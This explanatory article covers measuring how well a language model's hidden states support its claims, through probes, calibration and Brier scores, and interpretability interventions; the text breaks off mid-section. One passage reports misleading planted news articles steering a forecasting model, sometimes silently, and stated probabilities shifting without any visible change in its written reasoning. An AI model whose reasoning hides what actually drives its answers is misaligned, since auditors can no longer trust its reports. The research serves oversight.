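# Measuring how strongly a language model's internal states support its claims

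## The question, the tools and four meanings of support

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. Much of what it writes makes claims about the world, and readers can seldom tell from the wording alone whether a claim is well supported or a guess. To look for signs of this, researchers examine the probabilities the model gives to its words, ask it how sure it is, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or read the numbers the network computes as it works. Research on these internal numbers aims to give each claim a score that reflects how well supported it is, on a scale that means the same thing from one claim to the next.

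A language model could write that coal coke, the fuel of blast furnaces, releases 24.8 million Btu of heat per short ton. It could as easily write 28.0 million. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, gives 24.8 as the reference answer to one of its questions and 28.0 as an example of an incorrect reply. A reader without a table of fuel values has no way to tell which figure is correct.

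Suppose a display next to the sentence shows the number 0.9 and the words "well supported". The number might mean that nine in ten answers with this score are right. It might also mean that a document in the conversation contains the figure, that the figure appeared many times in the model's training data, or that engineers regard the value as well established. A method that measures one of these four quantities may miss the others.

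Leading models still give many wrong answers when they could have declined. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs the current version of the coke question's benchmark on 3,000 private questions, once each and without tools (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). In the original design, Jackson and colleagues instructed the model to answer only if it was confident and told it that declining was better than answering wrongly. The firm then computes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions not answered fully correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reported a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.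 Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out every question the model got right. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12 questions in 100, more than half of the 21 it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a lower accuracy, 58%, but with a rate of 11% it gave wrong answers to only about 5 questions in 100. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

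A model can also have a high hallucination rate while judging its odds well. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would get about 60 right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. Its net score would be about 20, compared with zero if it answered none, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. The benchmark does show that wrong answers reach users in large numbers without a warning, but finding out whether the model held information that could have supplied one requires looking at more than its answers.

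### Inside the model, and three signals from outside

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from that position and the earlier ones and adds an adjustment to the list. The list at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, usually written h. It has hundreds or thousands of entries, none of them labeled. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) studies small Qwen2.5 models with between 24 and 36 layers, so even a short question produces hundreds of hidden states to choose from.

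After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the logit for "24" exceeds the logit for "28" by 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write "24" as "28". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

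A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for correctness, the researcher puts a few thousand questions with known answers to the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and position each time, and marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A fitting procedure then looks for a list of weights w and a single number b that make the following formula match the marks as closely as possible:

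p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the sum to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the probe's reading for that claim. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, 0.85 becomes 0.70 and 3 becomes 0.95. The sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). We can also measure the weight of a piece of evidence by the change in log-odds it produces.

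Two choices in this recipe matter more than the formula. The first is which token positions to read hidden states from. Ghosh and colleagues used the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on models that predict news events, pooling the hidden states across many positions, including those in the model's written reasoning. Their simplest version averages the hidden states, another learns which positions to weight more heavily, and a third records how the entries of the hidden states vary together along the text. They pool because, in their account, a single position holds only a compressed and filtered version of what came before it.

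Researchers also choose how to mark the examples a probe learns from. Sarfati and colleagues marked each forecast by whether it came true. Ghosh and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and marked whether its answers disagreed with each other more than was typical for that set of questions. Both teams could fairly call the result a confidence probe, although the first predicts truth and the second predicts consistency. With either kind of mark, a probe that works shows only that the hidden states contain something that correlates with the marks, not that the model uses it.

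Three signals that need no access to hidden states are alternatives to probes. One is the output probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. It is computed by converting the logits to token probabilities and multiplying them. The result describes a string of words more than a claim, so the probability is split among "24.8", "about 24.8" and "roughly 25", even though a reader would want the total.

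Stated confidence is the model's reply when asked how sure it is, and it depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues tried three formats on the same questions: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels from certain to no idea, and a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. They decided in advance that formats would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 to count as agreeing, but the three pairs had correlations of 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In the third format, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on more than a quarter of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.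 The five models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent, but the finding is a reason not to treat a stated 90% as a property of the claim.

Sampling agreement is how often repeated answers to one question agree in meaning. The tester asks the question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. One common measure is semantic entropy, which is zero when every answer falls in one group and grows as the answers spread out. The method is slow because the model has to generate a new answer for each sample. It also misses mistakes that the model has learned thoroughly, since the model will repeat them in every sample.

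### How to score a confidence number

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A calibrated source is right on 70% of the claims to which it gives 70%. The usual summary of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction that turned out right, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

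ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc(b) is the fraction of claims in bin b that are right, and conf(b) is the average confidence in those claims.

A small example shows the weakness of this measure. Anna has to give a confidence for each of ten claims, six true and four false. She knows nothing about the subject, but someone has told her that six in ten are true, so she gives 60% to every one. Her calibration error is zero because exactly 60% of the claims are true, but nobody could use her numbers to decide which claims to trust.

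A good Brier score is harder to get with so little effort. The score, introduced in a 1950 paper by Brier on weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Some works add up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score. Anna's score is 0.24, which is the sum of 0.4² for each of the six true claims and 0.6² for each of the four false ones, divided by ten.

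The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the usual definition: the expected score is at its best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, and any other report does worse. For a claim with a true chance t of being right, a forecaster who reports q can expect a Brier score of

t(1 − t) + (q − t)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second disappears only when q equals t. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 gives 0.30, so anyone graded that way learns to overstate their confidence. Cross-entropy, which probe training usually minimises, is also strictly proper. That helps explain why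 probes are often well calibrated on questions like the ones in their training set, and why good calibration there is weak evidence about anything else.

Discrimination, the ability to rank right claims above wrong ones, is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration.

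The Brier score contains both qualities, and a little algebra separates them. Put the claims with the same confidence into one group. By the formula above, the average squared error in a group is acc(1 − acc), the unavoidable spread of outcomes inside it, plus the squared gap between the group's confidence and its frequency. As *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out, the spread inside the groups equals the spread of all outcomes together minus the spread between the groups. The result is

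Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its frequency, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. A high value means that the forecaster has sorted the claims into groups with different frequencies. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the score of Anna's method. The split into these three terms is exact when all the claims in a group have the same confidence and approximate otherwise.

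*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the three-part form to Murphy (1973) and draws from it the minimum standard that a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability error, which means it scores better than always predicting the base rate. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition beyond squared error to strictly proper scores for outcomes with any finite number of values.

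Ben and Clara also estimate the probability that each of Anna's ten claims is true. Ben knows the subject a little. He gives 80% to five claims, four of them true, and 40% to the other five, two of them true. Clara knows the subject perfectly but avoids low numbers. She gives 95% to the six true claims and 75% to the four false ones.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
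|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Clara | 0.33 | 0.227 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.227 | 1.00 |

Clara has by far the worst calibration error, and the measure does not distinguish Ben from Anna. Yet Clara's judgements are the most informative. After checking a batch of her past judgements, anyone can recalibrate her numbers by reading 95% as "true" and 75% as "false", which reduces her Brier score to zero. Recalibration cannot help Anna, because her numbers contain no information about which claims are true.

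A case similar to Anna's appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the 842 questions for which all three were available. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so assigning every answer a 28% chance of being correct would give a Brier score of about 0.202.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
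| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but the worst Brier score, because its adjusted values cluster near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, they never rose above 50%. Sampling agreement has the worst calibration but twice the resolution of stated confidence. ECE also depends on the number of bins. The probe's ECE fell by about a third when the number of bins went from 15 to 10, with no change in the underlying readings. The ranking in the last column is weak evidence about probes in general, since the probes in this study learned to predict disagreement among samples, not correctness.

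### Four meanings of support

All these scores compare a number with one fact about a claim, whether it is right, but "support" covers more than that. For example, suppose a parent asks a model about birthday parties and the reply includes the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive. People have repeated this for decades, in parenting guides and on television, but double-blind controlled trials have generally found no such effect.

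*Chance of being correct* is how often answers like this one are right. Calibration presupposes this meaning, but its definition doesn't specify which answers count as "like this one". A group has to be chosen because a single claim is either true or false and has no frequency of its own. Suppose a probe returns 0.8 for the sugar claim, which is false. If 80% of all answers with that reading are right, the probe is calibrated, and the sugar claim is among the other 20%. But among popular beliefs about children's health, the share of right answers at the same reading might be only 40%, and 0.8 would then be far too high.

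*Evidence in the prompt* is how well the material given to the model supports the claim. If the parent had pasted in a magazine column in which a teacher describes wild afternoons after children eat cake, the prompt would support the claim. A summary of a blinded trial would count against it. Neither would change the truth about sugar or what the model learned in training. This meaning is the one that matters for much everyday work. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know whether that contract contains a clause, not whether such contracts usually do. The forecasting systems that Sarfati and colleagues studied also depend on evidence in the prompt, since their prompts include news articles relevant to the question.

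*Training exposure* is how often the claim appeared in the training data, and in how many independent sources. The sugar claim must have appeared often, but it may have had far fewer independent sources than a raw count of mentions suggests, because a thousand web pages that copy one another amount to a single source. Exposure is a property of the training data, so one could in principle measure it by searching that data without running the model, although developers of leading models seldom let outsiders search theirs.

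*Evidence grade* is how strong the world's evidence for the claim is, as judged by experts who have reviewed it. Panels that write medical guidelines often sort bodies of evidence into levels from high to very low. A grade needs a direction as well as a level. For example, the evidence on sugar and behaviour is fairly good, but it counts against the claim. A grade also doesn't settle whether a claim is true, since an early hypothesis that rests on a single weak study may deserve a low grade and still turn out to be right ten years later. Grades change when new trials appear, so a model that finished training last year cannot have stored a grade that a panel revised last month.

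For the sugar claim, exposure is high, the grade is unfavourable, the evidence in the prompt depends on what the parent pasted, and the chance of being correct depends on which other claims it is grouped with. The coke figure is nearly the reverse case. Jackson and colleagues drew their questions from authoritative sources and chose ones that only an expert would be likely to answer. The heating value of coke has a solid measurement behind it but probably appears in few places, so a score that followed exposure would rank it below the sugar myth.

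On an ordinary set of quiz questions, a probe that responds only to familiarity can get a good AUROC and, after recalibration, a low calibration error, because the statements in such a set that appear often in print are mostly true. Its makers could accurately report that it predicts correctness. Only a case like the sugar claim, where familiarity and truth don't match, would show that the probe tracks familiarity rather than truth. Psychologists who design intelligence and personality tests met this problem long ago, and they use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

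Researchers hold four broad views on how far hidden states can help. Some favour probes. They think hidden states contain usable information about how well supported a claim is, often more than the model's own words convey, and that a simple classifier can turn it into a calibrated number. Others want to trace the computation itself. They would trust a reading only after someone has found the mechanism that produces the model's confidence and confirmed its role by intervening on it. A third group thinks the outputs already contain the information, so a probe can add little to word probabilities, stated confidence or repeated samples once these are properly adjusted. The most sceptical researchers doubt that a model contains any single quantity that corresponds to support, and expect a probe to return a number even if no such quantity exists.

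## The case for reading support with probes

The case for probes starts from evidence that a model's hidden states can favor a correct answer that the model doesn't write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" an output probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. But a probe on its hidden states ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong candidates.

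The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but its readings were not reliable as probabilities. It gave 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", so anyone who treated 0.080 as a probability would have rejected a correct answer.

Training is a plausible reason for a model's words to convey less than its hidden states contain. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding only a correct final answer. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a lucky guess then scores as high as a well-founded answer, declining to answer scores as low as an error, and calibration isn't directly rewarded. They cite 2026 work by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would submit an answer or decline far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Yet to predict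 text well, a model has to compute how likely different continuations are, and it does this through its hidden states, whatever it later writes about its confidence.

A probe also takes very little compute. For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, it consists of 5,121 numbers: 5,120 weights and the constant b. The model doesn't have to generate any extra text for it.

### History

In 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested two ways for a model to assess itself in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the word "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output of the model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. P(IK) rose when they put relevant source material in the prompt, but it was poorly calibrated on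 new kinds of task. Later that year, Burns, Ye and colleagues used no labelled examples in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. Across six models and ten question sets, this method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used labelled examples to train classifiers to separate true statements from false ones.

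Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal a probe reads is strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the answer itself raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. They also found that their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills. Gekhman and colleagues later compared a probe with methods that use the models' outputs, measuring how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong one for the same question. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the probe's score was 40% higher on average than the best output-based score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe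 ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

### Training and rescaling a probe

Most of the early work measured ranking. Getting a usable probability takes more care at each step, and Xi and colleagues describe their steps in enough detail to repeat. They asked Qwen3-14B to reason through and answer 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and to state its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. The answers have to be the model's own because the probe is meant to predict when this particular model is wrong.

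Researchers then have to mark each answer. Simple text matching would reject "the FBI" where the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", so they often have another language model compare the two. These graders also make mistakes. In an audit of 200 graded answers, Xi and colleagues found one clear error, in which the grader treated two different World Cup stadiums in South Africa as the same place. They warn that the grader and the probe may fail on the same obscure questions, which a low average error rate would not reveal.

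A probe's readings also depend on the examples used to train it. Gekhman and colleagues wanted a probe that could rank answers to a single question, so they trained it mostly on pairs of a right answer that the model gave by default and a wrong answer that it gave when the same question was sampled further. This pairing makes about half of the training answers right, so the probe's readings may not match how often the model is right in ordinary use.

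A probe also needs a token position and a layer to read from. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, from the end of the written reasoning to the confidence number itself, and chose the last token before the answer. They tried all 40 layers and picked layer 24, about 60% of the way through the model. They made these choices on separate validation questions, because choosing the layer that does best on the test questions would partly select for luck.

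A fitting program then minimises the average cross-entropy over the training answers:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the reading and y is the answer's mark, 1 or 0. If an answer is wrong, the loss is 1.2 for a reading of 0.70 and 3.0 for a reading of 0.95, so confident mistakes count more. With thousands of weights and only about 10,000 answers, the program could easily fit chance patterns in the training set. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely.

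A trained probe can still be overconfident on new answers. The usual remedy is to rescale its readings on held-out data, meaning marked answers that played no part in the training. Write z for the probe's log-odds, w·h + b. Temperature scaling divides z by a number T, and Platt scaling multiplies it by a number a and adds a shift c:

temperature scaling: p = sigmoid(z/T)

Platt scaling: p = sigmoid(a·z + c)

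Suppose answers with z = 3, a reading of 0.95, are right only 82% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers that reading to 0.82. But temperature scaling leaves a reading of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a probe whose readings are all too high. Platt scaling can, because it includes a shift. A third method, isotonic regression, replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. None of the three methods can move a claim above one that the probe ranked higher.

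Rescaling isn't always necessary. Sarfati and colleagues kept the version of each probe that had the lowest loss on validation questions and used its raw readings.

The final test needs questions that played no part in training or selection. Repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so error bars should come from resampling whole questions rather than single answers. Control probes are also useful. In their work on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained some probes on random labels and others on shuffled hidden states, and both kinds performed near chance, as they should.

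### Overconfident forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues mainly study Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to predict news events. One question is which stadium will host the second leg of a Champions League tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. The prompt usually contains about five news articles. The model is asked for an answer and a probability, and told that a version of the Brier score will determine its reward. It is still overconfident, giving its answers an average probability of about 50% when about 37% of them are right.

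The team trained probes at all 36 layers, with three kinds of pooling and at seven points in the text. They chose a covariance probe, which records how entries of the hidden states vary together, at layer 21 near the end of the written reasoning. On 302 test questions with ten attempts at each, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but far too high when it exceeded 50%. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time.

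The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, so the two ranked the forecasts almost equally well, and the probe's advantage came entirely from the scale of its numbers. Rescaling the stated numbers might have removed much of their error, but the forecasting comparison uses them without rescaling. The figure of 0.044 may also slightly overstate the probe's performance, because the results that single out layer 21 come from the same 302 test questions.

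The probe kept its advantage on other question sets. On sports questions from a source outside the training data, its calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the errors were 0.140 and 0.178. The team also trained probes on two general-purpose models, using separate validation questions to choose the layer and type of probe.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
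|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The written reasoning of these models sometimes contains a draft answer or probability, which a probe could detect. After such cases were removed, the probe for GLM-4.5-Air still ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC 0.110 higher. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference shrank to 0.055, and its 95% interval included zero.

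Probes can also read support before a model writes any reasoning. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, they reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. When Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger model from the same family to answer at once, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions, with almost the same stated confidence. They reduced the generated text by 30% to 47%, without a measurable loss of accuracy, by letting that model skip the reasoning when its immediate answer was clear-cut.

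### Removing and planting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues then removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. For each pair they compared the change in the model's stated probability with the change in its written reasoning, which they measured by the overlap in words and characters, corrected for the variation between repeated runs. The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

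In a second experiment, each of 489 prompts contained one misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. In 81% of cases, the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it. In just 12 cases, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it.

Across both experiments, changes in a correctness probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the model's stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where removing an article had no visible effect on the model's reasoning, the probe's reading still moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of them.

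However, the 0.57 and the 0.22 are not directly comparable. The 0.22 covers only removals, while the 0.57 includes the planted articles, which may have caused larger shifts that are easier to follow. Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether an argument has changed, which could have lowered the 0.22. And the "behaviour" that the probe followed is the model's stated probability, which proved unreliable in the calibration test. If a fabricated article makes a model more confident in a wrong answer, a probe's estimate of the chance that the answer is correct should fall, not rise with the stated probability. The experiments support the narrower claim that hidden states can show the influence of evidence that the written reasoning leaves out, which still matters to anyone who audits such systems.

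### A probe trained on trivia

In a harder test, Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe without adjustment to three other sets of factual questions and to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B. Its last column is the Brier score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy on that set.

| Question set | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe | Brier, base rate |
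|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.416 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.532 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.052 | 0.236 | 0.053 |

The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, where the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 27% and the probe's readings fell with it, while stated confidence stayed high. A second model, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern on the factual sets. Across both models and all four of these sets, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence.

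On SimpleQA Verified, the probe's calibration error is about a ninth of that of the model's stated confidence, but its Brier score is worse than the base rate's (last column). Its reliability error of 0.019 exceeds its resolution of 0.004, so it fails the minimum standard for a useful forecast. The probe gave low readings on questions that the model nearly always got wrong, which is somewhat useful to a user who does not know the base rate, but the readings did little to distinguish the few right answers from the wrong ones.

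The probe was poorly calibrated on mathematics. Only about 6% of the scored answers were wrong, so almost all of its error of 0.398 must come from readings that were too low. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638. Stated confidence looks well calibrated only because the model nearly always claims to be very sure and, on these problems, is nearly always right. Rescaling the probe would probably have removed much of its error, but that would require a set of marked mathematics answers.

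A probe trained on mathematics does better there. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on school competition problems and tested it on harder contests. For Qwen3-8B, its calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for the best alternative. They repeated the test on a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked answers better, but the rescaled stated confidence had a lower calibration error, 0.125 compared with 0.143.

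The probe from Xi and colleagues mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't, and is much less useful for deciding which answer to believe. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948 when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.743 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. They also had Qwen3-14B answer each question 32 times and took the answer with the highest probe reading. That answer was right 77.8% of the time, hardly better than the 77.1% for the most common answer, although at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues had more success at ranking answers to one question, perhaps because they trained on pairs of answers to the same question.

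The probe also doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average reading was still 0.67.

Few users can see a model's hidden states, so the team also used the probe to make training data. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's own answers with the probe's readings, then trained the base version of the same model on the edited text. For example, the model had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's reading was 0.665, so the edited text gave 66. After this training, the average calibration error of stated confidence on the three other factual sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A variant that averages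 the readings for each question reached 0.099.

Training on the share of the model's sampled answers that were right gave a worse result, 0.227, even though that share estimates the model's accuracy on a question more closely than the probe does. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily to state what its hidden states already encode, but they say that their experiment does not prove this. The training does show that a model can state much of the information the probe reads.

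### Deciding whether to run a command

Calibrated readings matter more when a model acts. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) note in *MICE for CATs* that a request to remove one file could produce a command that wipes a disk. Their method estimates whether a model has called a software tool correctly. It converts each layer's hidden states into words as if that layer were the last, producing one draft of the command per layer. A classifier then receives each draft's similarity to the final command, along with the command's output probability. The team reasoned that a command that forms gradually deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers.

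The test of MICE's practical value gives one point for a correct call, subtracts a set number of points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for holding back. If a wrong call loses nine points, the system should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. At that setting with Llama 3 8B, acting on the raw output probability lost 0.32 points per request, while the best version of MICE gained 0.02. When a wrong call lost one point, it gained 0.10. These gains are small, but a system that never acted would have earned zero.

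### The usual comparison is with stated confidence

Most of these studies compare a probe with the model's stated confidence. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models, using internal signals at the first token of the answer. On TriviaQA, its best classifier for Llama 2 13B predicted whether an answer was right 78% of the time. Asking the model for its confidence gave 60%, and always guessing the more common outcome gave 59%. But asking Llama 3 8B about an answer it had just given worked as well as the classifier, at 79% against 78%.

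The model's stated confidence is the natural alternative to a probe because users can get it, but a fair test should rescale it too. Xi and colleagues rescaled it with isotonic regression, which reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. The probe still had a better Brier score, 0.081 against 0.128. On the three other factual datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average calibration error of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. These results are the strongest evidence for reading support with probes, since they show that the probe had information that no rescaling could add to the stated confidence.

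For several open models, probes have given better-calibrated estimates of the chance that an answer is correct than the models' own statements have, mainly on questions similar to those in training. Rescaled output probabilities are harder to beat. On Llama 3 8B's tool calls, MICE and the rescaled output probability both had a calibration error of about 0.04.

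## The case for tracing how confidence is computed

A probe can predict a model's confidence from hidden states that the model doesn't use to produce that confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found clear examples in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained probes at several positions in a prompt that asks the model how sure it is of an answer. At some positions, the probes predicted both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, but changing the hidden state there had no effect on the confidence the model stated.

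Researchers who favour tracing conclude that correlation alone does not show that a probe measures confidence. A probe that responds only to familiar names can have the same AUROC as one that reads a quantity the model computes when it fails to recall a fact. To tell the two apart, these researchers change the quantity they think the probe reads and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

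### Ways to intervene

Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a hidden state while the model runs. For example, a researcher could subtract the average hidden state for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence answers, then add the difference to see whether the model's stated confidence rises from 60% to 90%.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average output over many prompts. If a model can no longer name the capital of Connecticut after a researcher zeroes one layer, the answer depended on that layer.

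Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. A researcher could blank out the word "Volvo" in a question about the Volvo B58 so that the model no longer gives its original answer, then restore one hidden state from the intact run to see whether the model gives that answer again.

Zeroing and patching can both give misleading results. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, point out that zeroing an early or late layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent text, so a fall in accuracy may have little to do with the fact being tested. Patching can miss information that the model needs in several places at once. For example, when a model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring just one token of the name had little effect.

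### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and the answer, or it might assess every answer as it writes and store the result for later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities. Their prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma's own earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. Information in Gemma flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

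Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the rating. Adding a high-confidence direction raised it, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had its strongest effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break did not change the rating.

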